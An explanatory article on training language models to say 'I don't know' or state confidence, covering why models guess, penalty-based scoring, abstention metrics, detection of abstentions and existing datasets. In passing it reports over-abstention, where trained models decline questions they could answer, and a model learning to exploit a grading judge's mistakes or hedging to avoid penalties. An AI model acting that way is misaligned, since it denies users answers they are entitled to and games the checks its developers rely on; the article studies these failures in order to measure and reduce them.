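# Training Language Models to Express Uncertainty or Abstain

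## Why language models guess, and what abstention training tries to change

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict how text continues. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. The model will answer almost any question, even when its answer is no better than a guess, and it words guesses as fluently and confidently as facts. When such a guess is plausible but false, researchers call it a hallucination. Abstention training teaches a model to reply "I don't know", or to state how sure it is, when its answer would probably be wrong. Much of the published work uses open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify.

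Simply telling a model to admit ignorance does not work reliably. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

### Abstention, uncertainty expression and safety refusal

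Many papers use "refusal" for behaviours that need quite different training data. Abstention is declining to answer because the question has no answer or because the model's answer would probably be wrong. For example, a user asks for Kalai's birthday and the model replies "I don't know his date of birth". Uncertainty expression is giving an answer along with an estimate, in words or as a number, of how likely it is to be right. Asked for the capital of Burkina Faso, the model might reply "Ouagadougou, and I am about 90 per cent sure". Safety refusal is declining because an answer could do harm, as when a user asks how to make a nerve agent in a kitchen and the model replies "I can't help with that". This decision does not depend on whether the model could have produced correct instructions.

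*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, groups all of this under abstention. It defines a refusal function with three inputs, each scored from 0 to 1: how answerable the query is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the query and response fit human values. The system declines outright if any score is 0 and answers outright if all three are 1. For scores in between, the designer chooses how to combine them.

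That scheme is sensible for someone building a whole assistant, who needs one decision at the end, but it is less helpful for training or measuring abstention. If a model declines a hundred chemistry questions, it may lack the answers or may be treating chemistry as dangerous, and the number of refusals doesn't show which. The wording often doesn't help either. Wen and colleagues list five kinds of abstaining reply, and only one plainly reports a lack of knowledge or certainty; a bare "I cannot assist" fits either case. They also describe partial abstention, such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." A keyword search would count this as declining, while a reader would probably count it as a hedged answer.

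### Unanswerable questions and unknown questions

"I don't know" can be the right reply for two unrelated reasons. An unanswerable question is one that nobody could answer as worded, because it rests on a false premise ("Who was king of France in 1950?"), is ambiguous, omits a necessary detail, or concerns something no person has found out. An unknown question has an answer, but a particular model does not reliably give it. Judging by those three attempts, Kalai's birthday is unknown to DeepSeek-V3, although Kalai could answer the question.

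The difference matters when building a dataset. The label "unanswerable" applies to a question regardless of the model, so one set of examples can be used to train every model. Whether a question is "unknown" depends on which model is asked. A larger model may consistently answer a question that a smaller one can't, and training it on the smaller model's labels would teach it to decline questions it gets right.

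The two kinds of question also give a model different cues to learn from. The wording of the question about the French king hints that something is wrong. "When was this person born?" reads the same whether the person is Einstein or someone whose birth date appeared once in a local newspaper, so the model has to rely on some internal signal of how well it has learned the fact.

### The four knowledge quadrants

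*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) sorts questions put to a model by whether the model has the answer and whether its behaviour matches. To judge whether it has the answer, researchers sample several replies to the question and check how many are correct. They choose how many correct replies are enough. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) still describes the underlying concept as inadequately defined in existing research.

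| Quadrant | Does the model have the answer? | What it does | What training should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Yes | Answers correctly | Keep the question here |
| Unknown knowns | Yes | Declines | Move it to known knowns |
| Known unknowns | No | Declines | Keep the question here |
| Unknown unknowns | No | Answers wrongly | Move it to known unknowns |

None of the moves in the last column turns a "No" into a "Yes". Abstention training tries to match the model's behaviour to the facts it already has, without adding new ones. Most of the work is moving questions out of the unknown unknowns, because that is where an ordinary chat model starts. Cheng and colleagues found very few phrases such as "I don't know" and "not sure" when they searched the replies of Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model from Meta.

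Abstention training can also cause over-abstention, where the model declines questions it would have answered correctly before, moving them from known knowns to unknown knowns. Cheng and colleagues found that prompting a model to admit ignorance turned some of its wrong answers into abstentions but left many in place. Fine-tuning on examples converted far more of them, but it also made the model decline some questions it could have answered correctly.

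### Why models guess

The gaps in a model's knowledge go back to pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Bad source material is part of the trouble, but clean text would not remove it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that a model pretrained on error-free text will still generate errors. Their proof compares generating text with a yes-or-no task. Anyone can turn a language model into a classifier by calling a statement valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. If that classifier cannot tell true statements from false ones, the model must generate false ones too, at a rate

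error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid to erroneous statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small. For a birthday the ratio is tiny, since 364 dates are wrong for each one that is right.

Grammar and spelling follow patterns that a model can learn from examples, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthday questions. It predicts little trouble with capital cities, which the text mentions repeatedly. The result holds even when the training text contains many honest "I don't know" replies, so adding them to the pretraining data would not solve the problem.

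However, the bound applies to a calibrated model just after pretraining, and later training can break it. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the 2025 paper, likewise says that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. Yet later training often fails to teach models to abstain, and that failure needs explaining.

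Language models guess partly because of ordinary instruction tuning, in which developers show the model thousands of questions, each with a good answer. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) point out that this data takes no account of what the model learned in pretraining. The training pushes the model to give a definite answer whether or not that answer is already in its weights, and never shows it an example where the right response is to admit that it doesn't know. They argue that training only on correct answers therefore also teaches the model to guess. This is more a proposed mechanism than the result of an isolated experiment, but studies that Wen and colleagues review point the same way, finding that fine-tuning on material absent from pretraining raised the risk of hallucination.

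Grading also encourages models to guess. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues compared a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If the student's best answer has a 5 per cent chance of being right, writing it down earns 0.05 points on average, while leaving the space blank earns 0. The same holds for any chance above zero, so abstaining is never the better choice under right-or-wrong grading, however doubtful the student is. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore score higher than an otherwise identical model that always signals its uncertainty correctly.

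Most of the tests that developers compete on give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found this in nine of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined, including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (software repair) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions across many fields). The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply containing factual errors, so a hallucination may still outscore an honest abstention.

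Two OpenAI models show how much accuracy can hide. In the 2026 paper Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

By accuracy o4-mini wins, with more than three and a half times as many errors. The gap does not even reflect better knowledge. When the researchers added an instruction to always make a best guess, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and came out slightly ahead, at 21.8 per cent against 20.2. (Measures that count coverage, the share of questions a model answers, separately from risk, the share of those answers that are wrong, avoid this confusion.)

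The same paper tests more directly whether scoring models by accuracy discourages a fix for wrong answers. The researchers had four frontier models answer every SimpleQA question twice and asked each model whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the researchers replaced the answer with an abstention. With Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from roughly 28 to 9 per cent of questions, but accuracy also fell, from 71 to 61 per cent. The other three models lost accuracy as well, so a developer choosing between versions by accuracy alone would reject the method.

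This shows that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing, and it is reasonable to think that developers who select data, methods and models by benchmark score will end up with models that guess more. It does not show how much of any actual model's guessing arose that way. GPT-5-mini is evidence against a strong version of the claim, since OpenAI released it even though it leaves most SimpleQA questions unanswered, which lowers its headline score.

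### When abstaining is the better choice

The usual remedy is to charge for mistakes. Let a correct answer score +1, an abstention 0 and an error −λ, where λ is the penalty. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p).

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, that is, when p(1 + λ) > λ, or

p > λ/(1 + λ).

Kalai and colleagues credit the classic approach of penalising errors to work including C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems. The threshold is often called Chow's rule. When λ = 0, the threshold is 0, as in an ordinary exam. The table shows the average score for answering at two levels of confidence under three penalties.

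| Penalty λ | Answer only if p exceeds | Average score at p = 0.6 | Average score at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A model that is 80 per cent likely to be right should therefore answer when an error loses one point or three, and abstain when it loses nine. For a chosen threshold t, the penalty is λ = t/(1 − t). (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75; its own formula gives 3, the value in the 2026 paper.) Awarding t for an abstention, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error creates the same incentive and may be easier to explain.

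On the SimpleQA figures above, any penalty larger than about 0.08 points per error reverses the ranking of the two OpenAI models, putting GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini. At λ = 1, GPT-5-mini averages −0.05 points per question and o4-mini averages −0.56. Both would have scored higher by answering nothing, because each was right on fewer than half of the questions it answered.

The rule determines when to answer only once p and λ are known. The right penalty, λ, depends on the use: an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues propose writing the penalty into the question so that a model can adjust to it, but they concede that real users rarely state one. The model, or something attached to it, also has to estimate p, the chance of being right, and an overconfident estimate leads to too many answers. When the researchers stated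 penalties of 3 and 9, all four frontier models scored below zero without the consistency check, which is worse than they would have scored by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

### How training changes the behaviour

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. Each example pairs a prompt with the desired reply, and training adjusts the model's weights to make each successive word of that reply more probable. To teach abstention, Cheng and colleagues paired each question their model got right with one of its own correct answers, and the rest with a fixed sentence beginning "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge". SFT uses only examples of desired replies, so the data don't mark declining an answerable question as a mistake or indicate how bad a mistake it is.

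Abstention training can use preference pairs, each made up of two replies to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Training makes the better reply more probable relative to the other. The correct answer is marked as better than "I don't know" when the model can answer the question, and "I don't know" is marked as better than the model's wrong answer when it can't. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate model to score the replies.

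In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies during training, each reply gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. The scores often come from a reward model, a second network that has learned from preference pairs to predict which replies people would prefer. For factual questions, the reward can also come from a rule, such as the +1, 0 and −λ above. The choice of λ matters a great deal, because at λ = 0 the reward is plain accuracy and training would teach the model to guess. All three methods can update every weight in the model or only a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights that takes far fewer computing resources to train.

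## Choosing how to measure abstention before training

Anyone training a model to abstain should decide beforehand what would count as an improvement, because the usual scores can disagree about whether the same model got better or worse. Take an invented base model that answers all of 1,000 test questions, 600 of them correctly. After abstention training, the same questions come out like this:

| Base model's answer | Right after training | Wrong after training | Declined after training | Total |
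|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 480 | 30 | 90 | 600 |
| Wrong | 40 | 140 | 220 | 400 |
| Total | 520 | 170 | 310 | 1,000 |

### Why one score misleads

Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, falls from 60 to 52 per cent, so by that measure the training did harm. The hallucination rate, here the share of all questions answered wrongly, falls from 40 to 17 per cent, which looks like a great success. Accuracy on answered questions rises from 60 to 75.4 per cent (520 of 690), but it would have reached 100 per cent if the model had answered ten easy questions correctly and declined the other 990.

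Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, trace such disagreements to the value that each score gives an abstention. An abstention counts as a wrong answer in accuracy, as a right answer in the hallucination rate, and as halfway between the two in accuracy minus hallucination rate. This last score is equivalent to the scoring rule that gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, with λ = 1. Accuracy on answered questions excludes abstentions, so it doesn't reflect how many questions the model declined.

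With a penalty of λ per error, the base model scores 600 − 400λ and the trained model 520 − 170λ, so the trained model scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.35. This score is a sound basis for choosing between the two when the right penalty is known, but it doesn't show how well the model picks the questions to decline. If the base model declined 310 questions at random, it would lose about 186 right answers and 124 wrong ones, and its hallucination rate would drop to 27.6 per cent without any skill in choosing which questions to decline.

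The remedy is to report coverage and risk separately:

coverage = questions answered / all questions = 690/1,000 = 0.69

risk = wrong answers / questions answered = 170/690 = 24.6%

Declining at random lowers coverage and leaves risk where it was, at 40 per cent.

### Prudence, over-conservativeness and honesty

Coverage and risk describe the trained model without reference to what it could do before. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, instead follow each question from the base model to the trained one. Their prudence score looks at questions the base model did not get right, and over-conservativeness looks at those it did:

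prudence = declined / (declined + answered wrongly) = 220/(220 + 140) = 0.61

over-conservativeness = declined / all questions the base model got right = 90/600 = 0.15

honesty = ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness) = 0.73

The prudence score excludes the 40 questions that went from wrong to right. If the base model had declined some questions, the score would group them with the ones the model answered wrongly.

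The honesty score has a practical minimum of 0.5, so a score of 0.73 is less impressive than it sounds. A model scores 0.5 if it never declines (prudence and over-conservativeness are both 0) or always declines (both are 1), and a model that declines at random also averages 0.5.

The 30 right answers that turned wrong also don't affect the honesty score. If training had turned 130 right answers wrong, leaving 380 right, honesty would still be 0.73. Yang and colleagues treat such losses as a separate problem from dishonesty and report accuracy as well to detect them. One of their results shows why both measures are needed. When they added 284 multiple-choice examples to the training data of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, its honesty score on MMLU, a test of four-option exam questions, rose from 52.7 to 67.2 per cent. But the model was also declining 45 per cent of the questions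 it had previously got right, and its accuracy had fallen from 49.9 to 33.7 per cent.

These scores also depend on the base model. A strong model gets different, and probably harder, questions wrong than a weak model does, so equal prudence scores for the two don't mean equal skill.

### Measures that need a confidence score

The remaining standard measures require a confidence estimator, which gives each answer a number for how likely it is to be right. The simplest estimator averages the log-probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. Others use the model's response when asked whether its answer is true, the agreement in meaning among several sampled answers, or a small classifier, called a probe, trained on the model's internal activations.

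Suppose an estimator sorts the base model's 1,000 answers into three bands:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 340 | 60 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 290 | 174 | 116 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 310 | 86 | 224 | 0.28 |

A developer can now make the base model abstain without any training, by withholding every answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. Showing only the top band gives coverage 0.40 and risk 15 per cent. The top two bands give 0.69 and 25.5 per cent, and all three give 1.00 and 40 per cent. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible threshold produces the **risk–coverage curve**. Its area summarises the whole curve in one number, and lower is better:

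AURC = ∫₀¹ r(c) dc,

where r(c) is the risk at coverage c. If answers within a band come in random order, the area here is 0.23. An uninformative estimator would give 0.40, and one that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would give 0.09. Even a perfect ranking can't reach zero, because at full coverage the model still makes its 400 errors.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, isolates the ranking:

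AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻),

where s⁺ is the confidence of a randomly chosen right answer and s⁻ that of a randomly chosen wrong one. There are 600 × 400 = 240,000 such pairs in the example. Counting ties as half, the right answer wins 184,500 of them, for an AUROC of 0.77. A useless estimator scores 0.5 and a perfect one 1.

**Average precision** (AP) is the main measure in *R-Tuning*, where Zhang, Diao and colleagues rank answers by a mixture of the model's probability for the answer and its probability for saying it is sure. Going down the ranking one threshold at a time,

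AP = Σₖ [R(k) − R(k−1)] × P(k),

where P(k) is the share of answers above threshold k that are right, and R(k) is the share of all right answers that lie above it. The three bands give 0.57 × 0.85 + 0.29 × 0.74 + 0.14 × 0.60 = 0.78.

If a model's confidence ranks its answers no better than chance, its average precision equals its accuracy, which is 0.60 in the example. A model can therefore raise its score by answering more questions correctly, without getting better at recognizing what it doesn't know. In *R-Tuning*, a 3-billion-parameter model scored about 25 per cent on MMLU after training, roughly what random guessing among four options would give if confidence were also uninformative.

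**Expected calibration error** (ECE) asks whether the stated numbers are true. It groups answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, weighting each band by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where band m holds nₘ of the N answers. Here it is 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.29 × 0.20 + 0.31 × 0.32 = 0.20, so stated confidence misses actual accuracy by 20 percentage points on average. In every band the model claims too much.

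A model can do well on calibration and badly on ranking, or the reverse. If the base model gave 60 per cent confidence to every answer, its calibration error would be zero and its AUROC 0.5, because the number would match its average accuracy but wouldn't help in choosing which answers to withhold. Halving every confidence in the table would change the calibration error but not the AUROC. Calibration matters when a model states its confidence to users, who will take the number at face value. If the model only answers or abstains, ranking matters more because the developer can move the threshold.

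Both measures also depend on the estimator. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, applied three estimators to Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. All three ranked answers well, with AUROC above 0.91, but their calibration errors were 0.039, 0.098 and 0.122. The lowest error came from a separate model trained to process Qwen's reasoning, so it partly reflects that second model's performance. The highest came from sampling Qwen repeatedly and counting how often it answered, which is closer to its actual behaviour.

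### Comparing models at the same coverage

Zhang, Wang and colleagues give an example of why comparing two models' risk means little unless their coverage matches. One model answers 5 per cent of questions and gets 99 per cent of those right, while the other answers 80 per cent and gets 90 per cent of those right.

| | Answers 5% | Answers 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on answered questions | 99% | 90% |
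| Accuracy on all questions | 4.95% | 72% |
| Hallucination rate | 0.05% | 8% |

The first model has the lower hallucination rate and the second has the higher accuracy, but neither result shows which is better at choosing when to abstain. The second might also reach 99 per cent if it answered only the 5 per cent of questions on which it was most confident.

A filter with an adjustable threshold can operate at any point on its risk–coverage curve. A model trained to abstain usually gives a single point, because its tendency to abstain is fixed in its weights. To compare the two at matched coverage, researchers measure the share of questions the trained model answers, set the filter's threshold so that it answers the same share, and compare the risks.

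In the 1,000-question example, the trained model answers 690 questions with a risk of 24.6 per cent, compared with the base model's 40 per cent. Most of that reduction is possible without training. Withholding the base model's answers in its lowest confidence band also leaves 690 answers, 176 of them wrong, for a risk of 25.5 per cent. The trained model makes six fewer errors than that, a difference far too small to trust on a test of this size.

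The same counts show where the six errors went. Two things can reduce the base model's 400 errors: changing wrong answers into right ones, less any right answers spoiled on the way, and declining questions the model would have got wrong. At fixed coverage,

risk = (initial errors − net corrections − errors withheld) / questions answered.

The trained model scores (400 − 10 − 220)/690 and the filter scores (400 − 0 − 224)/690. The filter is slightly better at choosing what to withhold, since its 310 abstentions include 224 wrong answers, against 220 for the trained model. The trained model does better overall because it answers better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call these two skills distinguishing ability and answering ability. In their preliminary experiments, most of the advantage of abstention training over a strong filter came from answering ability.

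A comparison at matched coverage holds at the trained model's coverage, but the result may reverse elsewhere on the curve. Adding a filter to the trained model extends the comparison only to lower coverage, because there are no answers to restore for the questions it declined. The comparison also needs a rule for malformed replies. Zhang, Wang and colleagues dropped any question on which one of the methods produced an unusable reply, because most of these replies came from models before training and counting them as errors would have unfairly favoured their own method. Finally, the comparison requires a saved record of the base model's answer and confidence for every test question.

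### The Refusal Index

Some models have no usable confidence score, and companies that sell access to closed models often don't expose the probabilities. In October 2025, Pan and colleagues proposed the Refusal Index, which needs only the model's replies. It measures what they call knowledge-aware refusal, the ability to decline the right questions. The index is the rank correlation, across questions, between the model's probability of declining and its probability of being wrong if it has to answer. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to its errors.

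Nobody can observe those probabilities from single replies, so the method estimates the correlation from two runs. In the first run the model may decline. In the second, the researchers repeat only the declined questions, with a prompt that tells the model always to answer. For the trained model in the example, suppose the forced answers match the base model's old ones, so that 90 are right and 220 wrong:

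| | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Declined at first | 220 | 90 |
| Answered at first | 170 | 520 |

The method then assumes that each question has two hidden scores, one for the model's reluctance to answer and one for the question's difficulty, which follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The model declines when reluctance passes one threshold and errs when difficulty passes another. The overall rates of declining (0.31) and of error (0.39) fix the thresholds, and a computer searches for the ρ that makes the four counts most probable. It is about 0.65 here. A standard formula converts it to a rank correlation:

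Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2) ≈ 0.64.

The Refusal Index is meant to correct for how often a model abstains. Prompting a model to be more cautious usually raises its accuracy on the questions it still answers, even if it gets no better at identifying which answers are wrong. Pan and colleagues gave five open models four prompts urging different degrees of caution, and measured how much each score varied by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. This ratio averaged 0.09 for the Refusal Index, 0.19 for accuracy on answered questions, and 0.22 for the F-score, a common average of that accuracy and overall accuracy. The index also correlated at 0.85 with an AUROC that took 100 samples per question to compute.

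The index can rank models very differently from accuracy. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 answered 34 per cent of questions correctly, declined 6 per cent and had an index of 0.28. Claude Sonnet 4 answered only 9 per cent correctly and declined 85 per cent, but its index was 0.52.

The evidence that the index is stable is weak in places. For Gemma-3-12B, the smallest of the five models, the index varied by 0.23, and the published confidence interval (−0.07 to 0.19) doesn't contain the published value of 0.25. Pan and colleagues also find that the index needs about a quarter more questions than accuracy on answered questions to give equally steady results. The index measures only ranking, so a model that answers nearly everything can score well while making many errors. Reports therefore still have to include coverage and risk alongside it.

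The second run needs a correct answer to grade against, so it cannot be used on a test made up only of unanswerable questions. The natural measures for such a test are recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained, and precision, the share of its abstentions that were called for. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests abstention across many kinds of unanswerable question, relies mainly on recall because the models it tested seldom abstained without cause. That may no longer be true after abstention training, so precision then deserves equal attention. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2025) bases its scoring on a table that crosses answerable and unanswerable questions with the model's response.

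### Detecting an abstention in free text

All of these numbers require sorting the replies into right, wrong and declined. The simplest method is a keyword list. Yang and colleagues count a reply as "I don't know" if it contains any of seven strings, including "i apologize", "not familiar with" and "i'm not able to". This suits a model trained to decline with one fixed apology, but it is riskier for a base model that has no fixed wording for declining. One of the seven strings is "however", which also appears in many ordinary answers.

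Pan and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty by telling the model to write a fixed word when it declines. A program searches for that word, and a second language model grades the remaining replies. A language model can also judge abstention from the reply alone, and several teams have compared such judges with human annotators. The judge in *AbstentionBench* was 88 per cent accurate on a hand-labelled sample. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), five annotators labelled 300 replies, and the judge matched their verdict on 96.3 per cent. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini judged 100 of its own replies to unanswerable questions and agreed with a human annotator on 84.

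The mistakes are usually false alarms, in which a reply is wrongly counted as an abstention. These made up 10 of the 16 disagreements in the GPT-4o-mini check. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which concerns models carrying out tasks instead of answering short questions, the judge differed from the human majority on only 4 of 200 replies, and all four were false alarms. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports the most detailed check, of a detector that combines keywords with a judge. The detector found 43 abstentions in 100 replies, while the human majority found 33. Most of the false alarms arose because the judge gave too much weight to hedging language. Some of the replies discussed missing information at length but still ended with a definite answer.

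Errors of that size can be larger than the effect of training. The detector caught 90.9 per cent of real abstentions and wrongly flagged 19.4 per cent of the other replies. In the example, it would count about 416 abstentions instead of 310 and put coverage at 0.58 instead of 0.69. Short factual answers are probably easier for a detector to classify than long reasoning, but a team can check this by labelling a couple of hundred replies by hand, from both the base model and the trained one. If the detector is more accurate on one model's style than the other's, part of the measured improvement will come from the detector.

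When a judge grades correctness during training, the model being trained may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used one model to judge answers during training and a different one for the final test.

### Answers that hedge but are correct

Published work sometimes counts partial abstentions, such as "I'm not sure, but I think it's Ouagadougou", as answers and sometimes as abstentions. Yang and colleagues call a reply "loosely correct" if it contains the right answer, with or without an "I don't know" phrase, and include it in accuracy. If the reply does contain such a phrase, their keyword rule also counts it as an abstention in the prudence and over-conservativeness scores. The grading instructions in *Over-Searching* count a right answer as correct even when the model adds that it would have to double-check. Pan and colleagues' grader also accepts hedged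 answers, but it treats any reply containing their set word for declining as an abstention.

The most defensible rule is to count a reply as an answer if it commits to one, grade that answer right or wrong, and record any hedge separately as an expression of uncertainty. Calibration measures can then be used to test whether hedged answers are wrong more often. Hedged answers that are wrong must count as wrong, or a model could avoid every penalty by adding "I'm not sure" to its guesses. Suppose 60 of the 310 abstentions in the example contain a hedged answer, 20 of them right and 40 wrong. Counting them as answers raises coverage from 0.69 to 0.75 and risk from 24.6 to 28 per cent.

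An exception makes sense when the application hides hedged answers from the user. *R-Tuning* trains a model to answer and then state whether it is sure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues count every "unsure" reply from such a model as an abstention, which is fair only if the user doesn't see the answer.

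## Existing instruction and preference datasets with uncertainty examples

Several published datasets contain questions a model should decline or replies that admit doubt, but few are ready to train on. SQuAD 2.0, SelfAware, Known-Unknown Questions, ALCUNA and UnknownBench contain questions that have no answer, usually alongside ordinary questions for comparison. Idk, R-Tuning, Alignment for Honesty, HoneSet and Recall Rewrite come from studies that fine-tuned models to be more honest. UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mixture are far larger collections of preference pairs for training general assistants, in which a judge scored replies on honesty and other qualities.

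In the table, "model-specific" labels come from testing the model that the developer will train. A dash means the size or licence needs to be checked on the download page.

| Dataset | Year of paper | Size | Source of questions | Target answer | Model-specific? | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 2018 | Over 50,000 unanswerable | Crowd workers, about a given passage | Phrase from the passage, or no answer | No | — |
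| SelfAware | 2023 | 3,369 | Quora, HowStuffWorks; three question sets | Label only | No | CC BY-SA 4.0 |
| Known-Unknown Questions | 2023 | 6,884 | Crowd workers; three question sets | Label, category and reason | No | — |
| ALCUNA | 2023 | 8,857 in the part that Cheng and colleagues used | Generated about artificial entities | Abstention, in that use | No | — |
| UnknownBench | 2023 | 13,319 | Templates, FalseQA, Google queries | Label; short answers for some | No | — |
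| Idk | 2024 | 98,935 per model | TriviaQA | Model's own right answer, or a fixed sentence | Yes | — |
| R-Tuning | 2023 | — | Existing question sets | Answer, then "sure" or "unsure" | Yes | — |
| Alignment for Honesty | 2023 | — | Existing question sets | Answer, or "I don't know" | Yes | — |
| HoneSet | 2024 | 930 | Experts, expanded by GPT-4 | Queries only | No | — |
| Recall Rewrite | 2026 | 3,468 prompts | Open Assistant conversations | Shortened answer, or a refusal | Yes | — |
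| UltraFeedback | 2024 | About 61,000 pairs | General assistant prompts | Preferred and rejected reply | No | — |
| Tülu 3 preference mixture | 2025 | About 270,000 pairs | General assistant prompts | Preferred and rejected reply | No | — |

### Questions that nobody can answer

SQuAD 2.0, the oldest of these datasets, tests reading comprehension. The model gets a passage and a question, and some questions can't be answered from the passage. Crowd workers wrote these questions to look like answerable ones, so the model has to read the passage to tell them apart. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) object in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* that more information could make such questions answerable. The label "unanswerable" applies only to the question and its passage together. The dataset is therefore suited to training a model to answer from documents, but is of little use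 for training one to answer from memory, because the question may be quite easy without the passage.

Yin and colleagues built SelfAware to remove this dependence on a passage. They collected 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks, and three annotators with access to search engines judged each one independently. The team kept only the 1,032 questions that all three considered unanswerable. For comparison, the team added 2,337 answerable questions from the standard question-answering datasets SQuAD, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, choosing those closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones. In a sample of 100 unanswerable questions, 27 were matters of personal preference, 25 lacked a scientific consensus, 23 were philosophical, 15 asked about an imagined future, and 10 were arithmetic problems with too many variables.

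Some of SelfAware's labels look doubtful despite the strict requirement of three votes out of three. In one published example, John earns 6 dollars mowing lawns and 18 dollars weeding, spends "3 or 5" dollars a week, and asks how long the money will last. SelfAware labels this unanswerable, although "eight weeks at 3 dollars, or just under five at 5 dollars" is a complete answer. Two volunteers who sorted 100 questions from the set averaged an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 84.93 per cent, so their judgements didn't fully match the labels. SelfAware's licence, CC BY-SA 4.0, permits commercial use, but Yin and colleagues write that the data are for research only.

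Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023) built the Known-Unknown Questions dataset, described in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, from new questions written by crowd workers. Each worker received a category with examples, wrote a question and explained why its answer is unknown. A majority of three workers then had to confirm the category and the explanation. This produced 3,437 questions about future events, unsolved problems, matters of opinion, false assumptions, hypothetical histories and things described too vaguely. The team matched them with 3,447 answerable questions from the same three sources that SelfAware uses.

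The explanations are the most useful part of this dataset for training. Asked "What is the exact weight of a watermelon?", a model can reply that watermelons vary and ask which one the user means, which is more helpful than "I don't know". SelfAware has only the labels "answerable" and "unanswerable", so a developer who wants such replies has to write or generate them. *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* (2024) describes a method for training a model on explanatory replies it generates itself. Human evaluators compared 40 of these replies from each question category with the model's original ones and rated the new ones much higher.

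ALCUNA and UnknownBench contain questions about things that don't exist. ALCUNA changes the attributes of real entities to create artificial ones and generates questions about them. It was designed to test how well models understand new knowledge, but Cheng and colleagues used it to test abstention, since no model can have learned facts about a newly invented entity.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, assembled UnknownBench from three parts, each with an answerable control group:

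| Part | Unanswerable | Answerable | Unanswerable example | Answerable example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC (non-existent concepts) | 2,078 | 2,072 | What is the capital city of Eprurg? | What is the capital city of France? |
| FalseQA (false premises) | 2,365 | 2,365 | Name a reason why human blood is colorless? | Name a reason why human blood is red? |
| RefuNQ (altered real queries) | 2,173 | 2,266 | What is the orange stuff on my Wazzasoft? | What is the orange stuff on my sushi? |

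For NEC, Liu and colleagues took names for imaginary animals, foods, countries, medicines and sports from an online fantasy name generator and put them into 10 to 15 question templates per category. FalseQA comes from earlier work by Hu and colleagues. RefuNQ starts with 3,000 entries from NaturalQuestions, a set of real Google queries. Liu and colleagues dropped entries without a short answer, leaving 2,266, and used a program to replace one random noun in each question with an invented word. They checked the synthetic questions themselves.

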